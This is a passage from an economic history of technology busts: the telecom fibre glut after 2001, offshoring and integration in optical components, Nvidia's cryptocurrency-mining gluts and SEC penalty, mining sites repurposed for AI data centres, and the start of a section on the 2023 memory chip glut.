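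Other carriers inflated their revenue by swapping capacity. If two companies sell each other $100 million of fibre, each may report $100 million in revenue at once and spread the cost of its purchase over many years, though neither has gained any money. Some swaps had a real purpose, such as completing a network, but Beckert describes one that apparently had none. On the last day of a financial quarter in 2001, Enron and Qwest agreed on an exchange worth more than $500 million, consisting mainly of unlit fibre between Salt Lake City and New Orleans, where both companies already had plenty.

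Fraud may have prolonged the boom by making the business look profitable for longer, which would have helped carriers raise money. Honest accounts would have exposed WorldCom's losses sooner. But fraud doesn't explain the glut, because the surplus fibre was real and carriers with no comparable scandal also went bankrupt for lack of revenue.

### Loans from Lucent and Nortel

Lucent in the United States and Nortel in Canada made much of the equipment for these networks. Both offered vendor financing, lending customers the money to buy their products. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), Lucent's sales staff overrode the finance department, ignored warnings that customers might not pay, and offered enough credit to close each deal and maintain the double-digit growth that investors wanted.

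Suppose a new carrier buys $100 million of equipment from Lucent, using $20 million of its own money and $80 million borrowed from Lucent. At Lucent's usual gross margin of about 40 per cent, the equipment cost $60 million to make, so Lucent reports a sale of $100 million and a profit of $40 million. If the carrier fails and Lucent recovers a fifth of the loan, Lucent has received $36 million and lost $24 million. If a bank had made the loan, Lucent would have kept its profit. In either case, the failed carrier's creditors may sell the equipment second-hand to someone who would otherwise have bought it new.

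Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) shows how quickly its loans to customers went bad. By September 2001 customers had drawn $3 billion, and Lucent expected to lose $2.1 billion of it. A year later $1.1 billion was outstanding, and the company expected to lose $950 million of that. In fiscal 2001 and 2002 it set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans. It recovered some money the following year, so the provision had been slightly too high.

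Nortel had similar problems. In the third quarter of 2001 it set aside $767 million for unpaid bills and customer loans, according to a company statement carried by Tech Monitor, and another $750 million for surplus stock, mostly long-distance optical equipment. Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2003 reports that customers owed $1.12 billion on such loans at the end of 2002, and that Nortel expected to lose $824 million of it.

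The loans were not the main reason for the manufacturers' losses. Lucent lost $26 billion on its continuing operations in those two years, more than seven times what it set aside for bad debts and loans. Its revenue fell by 57 per cent, leaving it with idle factories and unsold stock. Vendor financing did make that fall steeper, because some of the earlier revenue had come from customers who could buy only with Lucent's money. Nvidia now supports some of its own customers financially, so it is often compared with Lucent.

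### Who bought the networks

360networks had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable. Columbia Ventures, a private American company that had made its money in aluminium, bought it for $18 million, about 2 per cent of its cost. The sale fits Shleifer and Vishny's argument that when a whole industry is in distress, specialised assets sell cheaply to outsiders. The cable cost $10 million a year to run. With each owner's outlay spread over 15 years, 360networks would have needed about $67 million a year to break even, while Columbia Ventures needed about $11 million.

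Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned company, bought 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing for $250 million in 2003. That valued the whole company at about $400 million, compared with the $22 billion of assets it had listed when it filed for bankruptcy.

Other carriers shed their debts in bankruptcy court and returned to the market. Beckert warned in 2002 that companies emerging from bankruptcy could set prices as if they had built their networks for a tenth of the cost. One chief executive had told him that bankruptcy was becoming almost a necessity to compete. But McLeodUSA, which went through bankruptcy in 2002, was back in bankruptcy in 2005, according to Caslon.

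Level 3 survived, although its shares had lost more than 95 per cent of their value. In 2002 it raised $500 million from a group led by the investor Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. By early 2007 it had bought the networks of Genuity, Williams and Broadwing. Local phone companies bought two of the older carriers. SBC took over AT&T in 2005 and adopted its name, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom in early 2006.

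A rough estimate from Hogendorn's figures is that the industry consolidated from the equivalent of eight equal-sized firms in 2001 to six in early 2007. This estimate takes the miles that companies owned in 2001 and regroups them by who controlled them in early 2007. CenturyLink later bought Qwest and Level 3, which lowers the estimate to five. That is still more than the three or four of the early 1990s, and the merged companies had far more fibre.

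The first failures gave buyers a reason to pay more. Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002) reports that the New York–Los Angeles price rose by 27 per cent between June and September 2002, as some of the most aggressive sellers withdrew and customers looked for suppliers that would stay in business. But prices between American cities fell by 55 per cent in the year to mid-2004, according to Wired, even though internet traffic had more than doubled worldwide.

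### Whether the bust was a gift to users

Many people have said that the bust benefited internet users at investors' expense, because users got a network for a fraction of what it cost to build. Cheap long-distance capacity did help users. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that a home broadband user needed about 20 kilobits a second of backbone capacity on average, including some slack. At $150 a month per megabit per second, that cost $3 a month, out of a typical broadband bill of about $50. At ten times the price, it would have cost $30, and unlimited broadband would have been hard to sell.

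Video benefited even more. A 155-megabit line can carry about 500 low-quality video streams of 300 kilobits a second. With the line half full on average, sending an hour of video from New York to Los Angeles would have cost about 80 cents at the price in 2000 and less than 7 cents in early 2002. Free video services such as YouTube, founded in 2005, would have struggled to cover the earlier cost with advertising. Companies that needed more capacity could also light existing fibre instead of waiting for a new route. Google and other large internet companies later leased unlit fibre to connect their data centres.

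Most users couldn't benefit from cheap long-distance capacity until they had a faster connection at home or work, and the boom had done little to make those connections cheaper. In a price index from the *Brookings Workshop on Communications Output and Productivity*, local bandwidth cost the same in 2000 as in 1995. The number of American broadband lines still rose from 2.8 million at the end of 1999 to 19.9 million at the end of 2002, largely because phone and cable companies were upgrading their local networks.

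The fall in long-distance prices did not make traffic grow faster either. Traffic had been doubling every year before the crash, and American growth slowed to 85 per cent in 2002, according to an estimate in Laser Focus World. In terms of the cobweb model, lower prices did not raise demand enough to absorb the glut.

Much of the price fall would have happened without a bust, since better equipment was making each bit cheaper to carry. The bust gave users only the part of the fall that took prices below what a healthy industry would have charged. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all American backbone traffic cost about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices. If a healthy industry would have charged twice as much, the bust saved users about $2 billion a year. He also estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary American networks. To match that, the saving would have had to continue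 for 75 years or grow a great deal as traffic did.

The glut may also have hurt users by slowing technical progress. With so much spare fibre, carriers had little reason to buy equipment that would increase the capacity of each strand. Laser Focus World reports that Japan's NTT was almost the only customer for systems that used an additional band of wavelengths, and the companies that made optical components cut their research.

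## Optical component makers after 2001

When carriers stopped building fibre networks, they also stopped buying the lasers and other optical parts that send data through them. Makers of these parts lost most of their sales within two years, and most of the American ones moved production to East Asia to cut costs. Detailed studies of that move are the clearest evidence that a bust can change the direction of a technology.

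### Separate parts or a single chip

A fibre link starts with a laser that produces a steady beam of one colour, so a system that sends 80 colours down a fibre needs 80 lasers. A modulator switches the beam on and off billions of times a second to encode the data. Switching the laser itself on and off is simpler, but the signal then blurs over long distances. At the far end, a photodetector turns the pulses back into an electrical signal.

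In the older design, the laser and the modulator are separate chips that workers align and fix in one package. In monolithic integration, the maker builds both on a single piece of semiconductor. This saves parts and assembly work, but a flaw in either device ruins the whole chip. Suppose half of all lasers and half of all modulators work. A company that makes them separately can discard the bad ones and pair the rest, so half of its output is usable. If flaws occur independently, only a quarter of the combined chips will work.

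Engineers hoped eventually to put a laser, a modulator, a detector and several other parts on one chip, which might connect the processors inside a computer with light instead of copper wire. Telecom companies bought optical components by the thousand, but the computer industry might one day buy billions. In the mid-2000s most makers could combine only two parts on a chip, and they depended on telecom sales to pay for the work of combining more.

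JDS Uniphase, a leading American maker, sold both integrated and separate modulators, and told investors in its fiscal 2003 annual report that the separate ones gave the highest performance.

### The collapse at JDS Uniphase

JDS Uniphase's quarterly sales rose from $87 million in mid-1999 to $925 million at the end of 2000, partly because it bought other companies. The table covers the years that followed. The company's fiscal years end in June, and the staff numbers are for the last day of each fiscal year.

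| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $3,233 million | $1,098 million | $676 million |
| Research and development spending | $326 million | $255 million | $154 million |
| Research and development staff | 2,350 | 1,240 | 674 |
| All employees | 19,948 | 9,222 | 5,489 |

The company's sales fell by 79 per cent and its research spending by 53 per cent, so research rose from 10 to 23 per cent of sales. The company protected research to some extent, but it still lost 71 per cent of its research staff. These figures cover the whole company, and by 2003 half of its sales came from products outside fibre optics, such as coatings for displays and colour-shifting pigments for banknotes, so its fibre-optic business had almost certainly shrunk more.

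JDSU lost $56.1 billion in fiscal 2001, which Compound Semiconductor's *No turnaround in sight for JDSU* (2002) called the largest annual loss in American corporate history. About $50 billion of that came from writing down assets, mainly the premium it had paid for other companies. It had bought several of them with its own shares, so the write-down used no cash. JDSU had almost no long-term debt, which helps explain how it survived a fall in sales that would have ruined most carriers.

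JDS Uniphase closed or planned to close 29 sites and buildings. It moved labour-intensive production to its factory in Shenzhen, China, and gave more work to contract manufacturers. It also cancelled many development projects and shifted its remaining research towards equipment for city and office networks, where it still expected growth. The bust had therefore changed what the company worked on before moving production abroad had any effect on it.

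Its four most important competitors left the business within nine months. Nortel sold its optical components division to Bookham in November 2002, Agere sold its business to TriQuint and Emcore in January 2003, and Alcatel and Corning sold theirs to Avanex in July. The buyers were smaller companies without a large parent to pay for research. But the industry did not consolidate as the memory industry had. In 2005 the seven largest component makers had 65 per cent of the market.

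### How moving abroad changed the cheapest design

In *Changing Paths*, Fuchs and Kirchain (2007) studied how a factory's location affects which design is cheapest. They gathered information from 23 companies, including 16 component makers that together held more than half of the market, and conducted over 100 interviews.

Their cost model covers every step of a device's production. For each step they entered about 25 figures, such as wages, machine time, machine downtime and the share of devices that pass. From these they calculated the machines, workers, floor space and materials a factory would need to produce a given number of good devices, and then the cost of each device. They checked the model by comparing the simulated factories with the companies' real ones.

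Only 2.3 per cent of combined laser-modulator devices made in the United States were usable, compared with 3.9 per cent of separate lasers and 7.9 per cent of separate modulators. At an output of 30,000 a year, the combined device was still $92 (14 per cent) cheaper than the separate parts, because packaging, assembly and testing were the largest costs in both designs and a combined chip needed much less of them.

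Moving production to East Asia reduced the same costs. Fuchs and Kirchain assumed an average wage of $2.60 an hour instead of $15, with factories running 360 days a year instead of 240. They also assumed longer breaks and a higher cost of capital. Under these assumptions, moving saved $193 on the older design. The table gives approximate totals calculated from these savings.

| Cost per device at 30,000 a year | United States | East Asia |
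|---|---|---|
| Separate laser and modulator | $655 | $465 |
| Laser and modulator on one chip | $565 | $380, if as many chips worked |

A company that stayed in the United States and adopted the new design would still have paid about $100 more per device than a competitor that made the old design in East Asia. To compete at every production volume, it would have had to raise its share of good chips from 2.3 to 3.3 per cent. Fuchs and Kirchain thought this was possible but would take time and money, while moving abroad seemed to offer an immediate saving.

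Making the new design in East Asia was the cheapest option in the table, but production engineers did not think they could do it. They expected production to halt in a factory far from the chips' designers. An American factory could go days without making a single good combined chip, and the designers had to visit the production line several times a day to find out why. A new product often replaced the old one before they had solved its problems.

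A company could in principle make the chips at home and move only the assembly to Asia, but aligning a powerful laser still depended on manual skill that was hard to teach. One company sent a team of American assembly workers to its new Asian factory for two weeks to pass on their techniques, without success. The companies in the study mostly used their Asian factories for simpler products.

The argument therefore depends more on skills than on wages. Cheap labour reduced the saving from integration only slightly, from $92 to $83 per device. If the Asian factories could have made combined chips as well as the American factories did, companies could have moved abroad and still had a good reason to integrate.

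The cost estimates for East Asia are also uncertain. None of the companies that supplied data on chip production made these chips there, so Fuchs and Kirchain based their estimates on differences they had seen in assembly plants. In assembly, some companies achieved better results in Asia after a difficult start, and others did worse.

Companies could not easily make the new design at home and the old design abroad, because both factories would have been too small. The cost per device fell by 15 per cent as output rose from 10,000 to 30,000 a year, and by very little after that, but the entire market for this kind of device in 2001 was 30,000. A larger market might have supported both factories, so the collapse in demand probably did more to force a choice than the difference in wages did.

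Fuchs and Kirchain also considered adding an isolator, a part that stops light from reflecting back into the laser. Nobody yet sold a chip that included one, so they generously assumed that integrating it would cost nothing. Even then, at an output of 100,000 a year, a transmitter with a separate isolator would be cheaper to make in East Asia if local suppliers could cut the cost of materials by 35 per cent. People at two companies thought a cut of that size was reasonable.

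Fuchs and Kirchain published a later version of the study, *Design for Location*, in *Management Science* in 2010. They report that seven of the eight component makers with American headquarters moved production abroad and made the older design there.

### Where the inventors went

*Gains from others' losses* (Yang, Nugent and Fuchs, 2016) used patents to examine whether companies did less work on integration, since a cost model can show only that they had less reason to do it. The study followed the inventors named on the patents of the 28 leading American makers of optical components for telecommunications, including after those inventors changed employers.

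After companies moved production abroad, they patented less in integration but more in everything else. They seem to have redirected their research, since a lack of money alone would probably have reduced their patenting in every field.

Most of the inventors left for companies outside the industry and stopped working on integration. Their new employers may have benefited from their skills, but the optics industry lost much of their knowledge. A significant minority of those who had worked on integration joined a single company, which had kept its production in the United States and went on to dominate the field. Infinera, a Californian start-up founded in 2000, fits this description. In 2004 it began selling network equipment based on chips that combined dozens of optical parts and carried ten signals of 10 gigabits a second each. Nokia bought it in 2025.

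The technology survived at one company, which could hire experienced people because its competitors were abandoning those people's speciality, so this was different from a general decline in innovation. But the technology's future depended much more on that company's decisions than it would have if several companies had kept developing it.

Patents are an imperfect measure because some are worth far more than others and companies keep some inventions secret. The companies also chose whether to move, and those with the least promising work on integration may have been the most willing to leave. In that case, they might have dropped that work even if they had stayed.

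Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* by studying a change in government policy that let Taiwanese electronics companies move production of some goods to China but not others. Most of the companies made several kinds of product, so the researchers could compare patents for goods that had become easier to move with the same companies' patents for other goods.

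Patents fell for goods that companies could now make in China and rose for other goods, much as Yang and colleagues had found in optics. Nearly all of the fall was in patents for new products, while patents for better production methods did not change significantly. If companies had lost the ability to innovate because their engineers were too far from the factory, patents for production methods should have fallen most. Branstetter and colleagues therefore think the companies' incentives changed because cheaper production made it more profitable to compete on price than on new products.

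Gu, Lileeva and Trefler (2026), in *On the Negative Consequences of Low-Wage Offshoring for Innovation*, find that moving production to a low-wage country increased innovation at the largest companies that did so and reduced it at the others. The largest companies can spread the cost of a new project over more sales. The optical makers had just lost most of their sales, so offshoring may have reduced their innovation.

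### How much to blame on the bust

There is good evidence that moving production abroad drew companies away from integration, but it is less certain that the bust made them move. Fuchs and Kirchain report that component makers competed to bring out the latest invention before the crash and competed on cost afterwards. The timing at JDS Uniphase is consistent with the bust causing the move, since the company started its reorganisation in April 2001, just as its orders were collapsing.

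But other electronics companies had been moving production to Asia for decades without a crash prompting them. Agilent moved its optical chip production to Singapore in 1988, when it was still part of Hewlett-Packard. Rising competition would probably have led more optical companies to do the same eventually. The bust may have made them move earlier, before factories abroad could handle the new design. All the companies in these studies went through the bust, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

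The bust is also hard to separate from a longer decline in American telecom research. Until 1984 the Bell System, a near-monopoly in American telephone service, funded a large programme of long-term research from its customers' phone bills. The government then broke it up, and the new phone companies left most research to equipment makers. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) concludes that research had been getting smaller and more short-term ever since. Heavy spending during the internet boom hid this decline, which became obvious when research budgets fell sharply from 2001.

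The break-up also made research more vulnerable to a bust. Phone bills bring in a fairly steady income, as they did even after 2000, but equipment makers' revenue depends on how much carriers invest. If phone companies had still been funding the research from customers' bills, much more of it might have survived.

The council's evidence for the decline came largely from testimony by people in the field, since reliable figures on industrial research are hard to compile. The council reported that basic researchers had moved to product development and that industry was publishing less. Some of the work moved to universities or other countries. The federal government did not make up for the fall in industry funding. The council contrasted this with the 1980s, when the chip industry's troubles led to SEMATECH, and recommended a similar body for telecom.

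### Optics after the bust

Optical equipment kept improving. In 2001 the best equipment in common use sent 10 gigabits a second on each colour of light. Equipment that sent 100 gigabits reached the market around 2010, and 800-gigabit equipment followed around 2020.

The main advance was coherent optics. A simple receiver measures only the brightness of the light, so each pulse carries one bit. A coherent receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, so it can also measure the timing of the light waves. The sender can then use four timings, worth two bits, in each of two polarisations (the directions in which the light waves vibrate). Each pulse therefore carries four bits, and 100 gigabits a second takes only about 25 billion pulses a second. A fast processor in the receiver also corrects the distortion that builds up along the fibre.

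Researchers worked on coherent receivers in the 1980s, but these became practical only when ordinary silicon chips were fast enough to do the necessary calculations. As with the workstations that replaced Lisp machines, progress came partly from processors whose development a much larger market had paid for. Nortel introduced one of the first commercial systems in 2008, six years after selling its components division. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, and its competitor Ciena bought the optical business and continued to develop the technology.

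Fibre capacity grew more slowly after the bust than before it. By Odlyzko's estimate, the capacity of each fibre grew 100-fold in the four years to 2001. Over the next nine years it grew about tenfold, from 800 gigabits a second to about 8,000. Makers had been preparing 40-gigabit equipment in 2001, but carriers with plenty of spare fibre bought little of it until late in the decade. Some slowing was inevitable, because the industry could not repeat the gain it made by going from one colour of light per fibre to 80. As traffic grew, better equipment became worth buying again because it let carriers carry more data on the fibre they already had.

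Integration returned as well, mainly because of data centres. The combined laser and modulator that Fuchs and Kirchain studied is now standard in the fast optical links between servers. Lumentum, one of the main suppliers, separated from JDS Uniphase in 2015 and makes many of these chips in Japan, at a factory it gained by buying a competitor. American companies had told Fuchs and Kirchain that their Japanese rivals might be well ahead in integration. The bust may therefore have moved some of this work abroad more than it delayed it.

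Other companies built optical parts on silicon in the chip industry's existing factories. Intel began selling silicon-based optical links for data centres in 2016. In 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with optical parts in the same package as the switching chip, which saves power because electrical signals travel a much shorter distance. The lasers are still in separate modules, partly because silicon is very poor at producing light. Without the bust, American companies might have built fully integrated chips sooner, but they would have had few customers outside telecom until data centres needed such fast connections.

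## Graphics cards and cryptocurrency, 2017 to 2023

Nvidia's AI chips developed from its graphics cards, and the market for those cards went bust twice before AI became the company's main business. In 2017, and again from late 2020, people bought huge numbers of cards to earn the cryptocurrency ether. Both times demand then collapsed, leaving Nvidia and its distributors with unsold stock. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 46 per cent in one quarter in the first bust and by 57 per cent over two quarters in the second.

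### What a card was worth to a miner

Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions. Until September 2022, miners competed to add each new batch of transactions by using computers to guess numbers until one solved a puzzle. The winner received new ether. As McDonald (2021) explains in *Ethereum Emissions*, the network adjusted the difficulty so that someone won about every 13 seconds, however many computers took part. Buying more graphics cards got a miner a larger share of the new ether but did not increase the total that miners earned.

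Bitcoin miners use custom chips that can only mine. Mining Ethereum required fetching so much data from memory that custom chips had little advantage over graphics cards, which have fast memory and are easy to buy. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 per cent of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022.

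AMD's RX 590 card made 27.31 million guesses a second and used 163 watts, according to *Green NFTs* (2022). On 20 May 2021 the whole Ethereum network made about 643 trillion guesses a second, so one card did about one part in 23.5 million of the work. The network issued about 13,300 ether a day, at two ether per win, and the card's share was 0.00056 ether, worth $1.69 with ether at $3,000. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour cost 39 cents, which left $1.30. The table shows how this daily profit changes and the highest card price a miner could recover within a year. It ignores transaction fees, resale value and the rest of the computer.

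| Conditions | Daily profit | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Ether at $3,000, electricity at 10 cents | $1.30 | $475 |
| Ether at $4,000 | $1.87 | $681 |
| Ether at $1,500 | $0.46 | $166 |
| Network twice as large | $0.46 | $166 |
| Electricity at 20 cents | $0.91 | $333 |

When the price of ether halves, an RX 590's value to a miner falls by 65 per cent, because the electricity bill stays the same. With ether at $1,500, few miners would pay the usual price for another card, but those who already owned one would keep running it until ether fell below about $690. Sales of new cards can therefore collapse while the network is still growing.

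### The glut of 2018

Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. In January 2018, shops were charging around $700 for Nvidia's GTX 1070, a card that had launched at $379. Ether peaked that month at about $1,400 and had fallen below $100 by December.

Nvidia also sold special cards for large mining companies, partly to leave more of its ordinary cards for gamers. Revenue from these mining products dropped from $289 million in the quarter to April 2018 to $18 million in the next. The network kept growing until August, then lost about half its computing power by early 2019. The lost power was equivalent to more than five million RX 590s, and miners who sold their cards were competing with shops selling new ones.

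Nvidia's gaming revenue nevertheless stayed high until October. Nvidia sells mainly to card makers and distributors, and it records revenue when it ships, whether or not anyone has bought the finished card. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that for two quarters the company had shipped more desktop gaming products than final customers wanted, and that for the next two it would ship fewer than they wanted so that distributors could sell the surplus. She put normal gaming revenue for the period at about $1.4 billion a quarter.

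| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue | Difference from $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $1,805 million | +$405 million |
| October 2018 | $1,764 million | +$364 million |
| January 2019 | $954 million | −$446 million |
| April 2019 | $1,055 million | −$345 million |

If final demand was steady at that level, distributors and card makers built up about $770 million of surplus stock in six months, more than half of a normal quarter's sales. Nvidia's revenue looked healthy during those months and then fell much further than final demand had.

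Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2018 that the company was "as surprised as anyone else" (Kelleher, 2018, *Nvidia’s Stock Plunges as Much as 19% as ‘Crypto Hangover’ Weighs on Revenue Growth*). Nvidia had expected gamers to buy more cards as prices fell. Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* quotes Huang saying that prices had also fallen more slowly than expected, presumably because sellers had paid boom prices for their stock.

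Nvidia's *FY2019 10-K* (2019) reports $270 million of inventory provisions (write-downs of stock that might not sell at full value) for the year to January 2019, up from $48 million the year before. Nvidia's own inventory nearly doubled, from $796 million to $1.57 billion. Besides mining, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed a weaker Chinese economy and disappointing sales of the first cards in the new Turing generation.

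### The regulator's order

In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised Nvidia for how it reported the first boom to investors. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) covers the two quarters from May to October 2017, when gaming revenue was up 52 per cent on a year earlier in the first quarter and 25 per cent in the second.

Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners. But its salespeople, especially in China, reported that miners were behind much of the new demand, and staff also estimated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. Investors and analysts kept asking about mining because they wanted to know whether the growth would last. Nvidia did mention mining in its quarterly reports in connection with its special mining cards. The SEC found that this gave the misleading impression that mining had no meaningful effect on gaming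 revenue.

Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million, about five hours' revenue at that fiscal year's rate, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to prove intent to mislead for the violations it found. Nvidia had disclosed the effect of mining in its annual report in February 2018, months before the glut appeared. This gave investors some warning, but they could not have learned from it how many unsold cards distributors held.

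### The second boom and bust

The price of ether began another steep rise in late 2020, when the pandemic had already increased demand for gaming and disrupted chip supply. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce And AMD Radeon Graphics Card Prices Drop Again Approaching MSRP* reports shop prices in Germany and Austria tracked by the website 3DCenter. Nvidia's RTX 30 cards sold there for 218 per cent above list price in May 2021, 85 per cent above at the start of 2022 and 6 per cent above in May 2022. Used cards were just as expensive. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) gives an average price of $2,235 near the peak for the RTX 3080, which had a list price of $699.

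Graphics card prices closely followed the price of ether. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) found that used prices of the best mining cards were significantly correlated with ether's daily price changes. In January 2022, when ether fell from about $3,700 to $2,700, Tom's Hardware recorded lower prices for all but one of the cards it tracked. The supply of new cards was also improving, so falling demand from miners was only part of the reason prices fell.

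Nvidia had tried to separate gamers from miners. It limited how fast many of its gaming cards could mine Ethereum, and again sold special processors for mining. These brought in $550 million in the year to January 2022 and almost nothing the year after. But gaming revenue fell from $3.62 billion in the quarter to April 2022 to $1.57 billion in the quarter to October.

In August 2022 Nvidia (2022) warned of about $1.32 billion in charges, mainly for surplus stock. The total for fiscal 2023 reached $2.17 billion, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. Of this, $1.13 billion was for goods that Nvidia had committed to buy but no longer expected to need.

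Nvidia blamed the world economy and pandemic restrictions in China. The charges covered data-centre chips as well as gaming ones. If miners had been buying only slightly more than 10 per cent of GPUs, their departure could not by itself explain a 57 per cent fall. Nvidia was also shipping less than shops were selling, as it had in 2018, so that its partners could clear their stock.

Neither bust reduced the number of companies designing graphics chips, and Intel started selling its own graphics cards in 2022. But EVGA, one of the largest American sellers of cards with Nvidia chips, left the business that September, mainly because of its poor relationship with Nvidia.

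### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. People who deposit ether as security now add new transactions, which takes very little computing.

The industry knew the change was coming, although Ethereum's developers had delayed it for years. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) uses charts of eBay sales to show that prices fell in advance. By August most new cards were available below list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Most GPUs Now Start Below MSRP* (2022).

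A week before the Merge, the network made about 874 trillion guesses a second. Based on McDonald's figures, a typical card made about 52 million, so the network had the equivalent of roughly 17 million cards. Kiffer and colleagues tracked where this computing power went by measuring the growth of other cryptocurrencies that people could mine with graphics cards. At the peak, at least 41 per cent of it was on those networks, but five months later about 12 per cent was.

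The other networks paid out far less, and the newcomers had to share it. Miners' revenue for a given amount of computing fell by 87.7 per cent. Just before the Merge, with ether at about $1,600, the RX 590 in the example would have earned 66 cents a day. At the new rate it would have earned 8 cents a day and used 39 cents' worth of electricity. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts by people who kept mining because they wanted the heat, hoped the coins would rise in value or believed in the cause.

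The equivalent of up to 15 million cards therefore stopped mining. Some owners sold their cards, and others kept them or rented them out. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, said they would use theirs for AI and scientific computing, though both reported major losses. Gaming cards were a poor substitute for AI chips in large systems because they had less memory and the connections between them were slower.

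### From mining sites to AI data centres

AI companies found the mining industry's electricity supplies more useful than its graphics cards. Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. The price of bitcoin had fallen by more than 60 per cent that year, electricity had become more expensive, and a large customer, the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, had gone bankrupt and stopped paying its bills. The Merge had little to do with the bankruptcy, since Bitcoin still uses miners.

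Core Scientific kept mining during the bankruptcy and emerged from it in January 2024. That June it signed 12-year contracts to provide about 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity to CoreWeave, which had started as an Ethereum mining company. In 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer. Other Bitcoin miners, including TeraWulf and IREN, also began converting sites for AI.

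Custom Bitcoin chips are useless for AI, and most mining buildings need extensive work before they can house AI hardware. Miners can switch off when electricity is expensive and cool their machines with simple fans, whereas AI customers usually want backup power, liquid cooling and fast network connections. The valuable part of a mining site is its connection to the electricity grid, which can take longer to obtain than anything else in a data centre. The unlit fibre left over from the telecom boom was similarly the slowest part to build and the most useful to a later industry.

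### Nvidia's research during the busts

Nvidia kept increasing its research spending through the first bust, and was spending more after the second than before it.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | $3,207 million | $542 million |
| October 2018 | $3,181 million | $605 million |
| January 2019 | $2,205 million | $647 million |
| April 2019 | $2,220 million | $674 million |
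| April 2020 | $3,080 million | $735 million |
| April 2022 | $8,288 million | $1,618 million |
| April 2023 | $7,192 million | $1,875 million |

Nvidia's *Q1FY20 10-Q* (2019) reported that revenue in early 2019 was 31 per cent lower than a year earlier and research spending was 24 per cent higher. Nvidia (2023) reported that revenue fell by 13 per cent in the second bust and research spending rose by 16 per cent. Part of these increases was share-based pay, which uses no cash, but even without it research spending rose by 29 per cent in the year to January 2019.

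New generations of gaming cards also arrived on a steady schedule, in May 2016, September 2018, September 2020 and October 2022. The AI chips were less regular. Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017, about a year after the chip before it, but took three years to announce its successor, the A100. The longer gap included the first bust, but little competition in AI chips is a more likely reason for it than lack of money. Nvidia spent $1.58 billion on buying back its own shares in the year to January 2019, so it could have afforded more research.

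Gamers did have to wait longer for better value. Nvidia launched its expensive Turing cards in September 2018 but held back the mid-range RTX 2060 until January 2019. Huang said the company couldn't launch it earlier "for all the reasons that I think everybody understands now", apparently meaning the unsold older cards. The RTX 2060 was 60 per cent faster than the GTX 1060 of 2016, but its list price was $349 instead of $249, so performance per dollar rose by only 14 per cent in two and a half years. In November 2022, when older cards were again unsold, Nvidia launched the RTX 4080 at $1,199. It was about 50 per cent faster than the $699 RTX 3080, so performance per dollar at list price fell by about 13 per cent. Weak competition and higher manufacturing costs probably contributed to these prices too.

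Nvidia could protect its research because it stayed profitable in every quarter of both busts. It had no fabs to pay for, and it held $7.4 billion in cash and securities in January 2019, while JDS Uniphase had to halve its research spending after 2001. Nvidia's other markets were also growing. Data-centre revenue rose by 52 per cent in the year to January 2019 and by 41 per cent in the year to January 2023, and much of its research served both gaming and AI. The second bust also ended with a stroke of luck, when ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a rush for AI chips. In the quarter to January 2024, Nvidia's revenue was $22.1 billion, up 265 per cent in a year, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*.

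Nvidia would have less protection if demand for AI chips collapsed. Gaming was 53 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2019. In the quarter to October 2026, according to figures from secwatch.observer, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 93 per cent, and no other part of the company is large enough to make up for a serious fall. Its purchase commitments are also much larger relative to its costs. In October 2018 they were $1.56 billion, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results*, or less than four months of its spending on the goods it sold. In October 2026 they were $390 billion, or more than three years of such spending at that quarter's rate of about $29 billion.

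## Memory chips from 2022 to 2026

The slump in electronics sales that left Nvidia with unsold graphics cards in 2022 also left memory makers with a glut. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, according to Hutcheson (2025) in *The Chip Insider*. By October 2026 memory was so scarce that one common DRAM chip cost 15 times as much as it had during the glut.

### The glut of 2023

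Many people bought computers and phones during the pandemic and did not need new ones afterwards. Worldwide DRAM revenue fell for three quarters in a row, to $9.66 billion in the first quarter of 2023, according to DRAMeXchange. In January 2023 alone, the contract price of an 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 type fell by 18 per cent to $1.81, as Asia Business Daily's *No Option but Price Cuts* reports. Low prices brought in few extra orders, because PC makers already had enough DRAM for 9 to 13 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM Prices Dropped 20% in Q1 2023, Will Keep Falling in Q2*.

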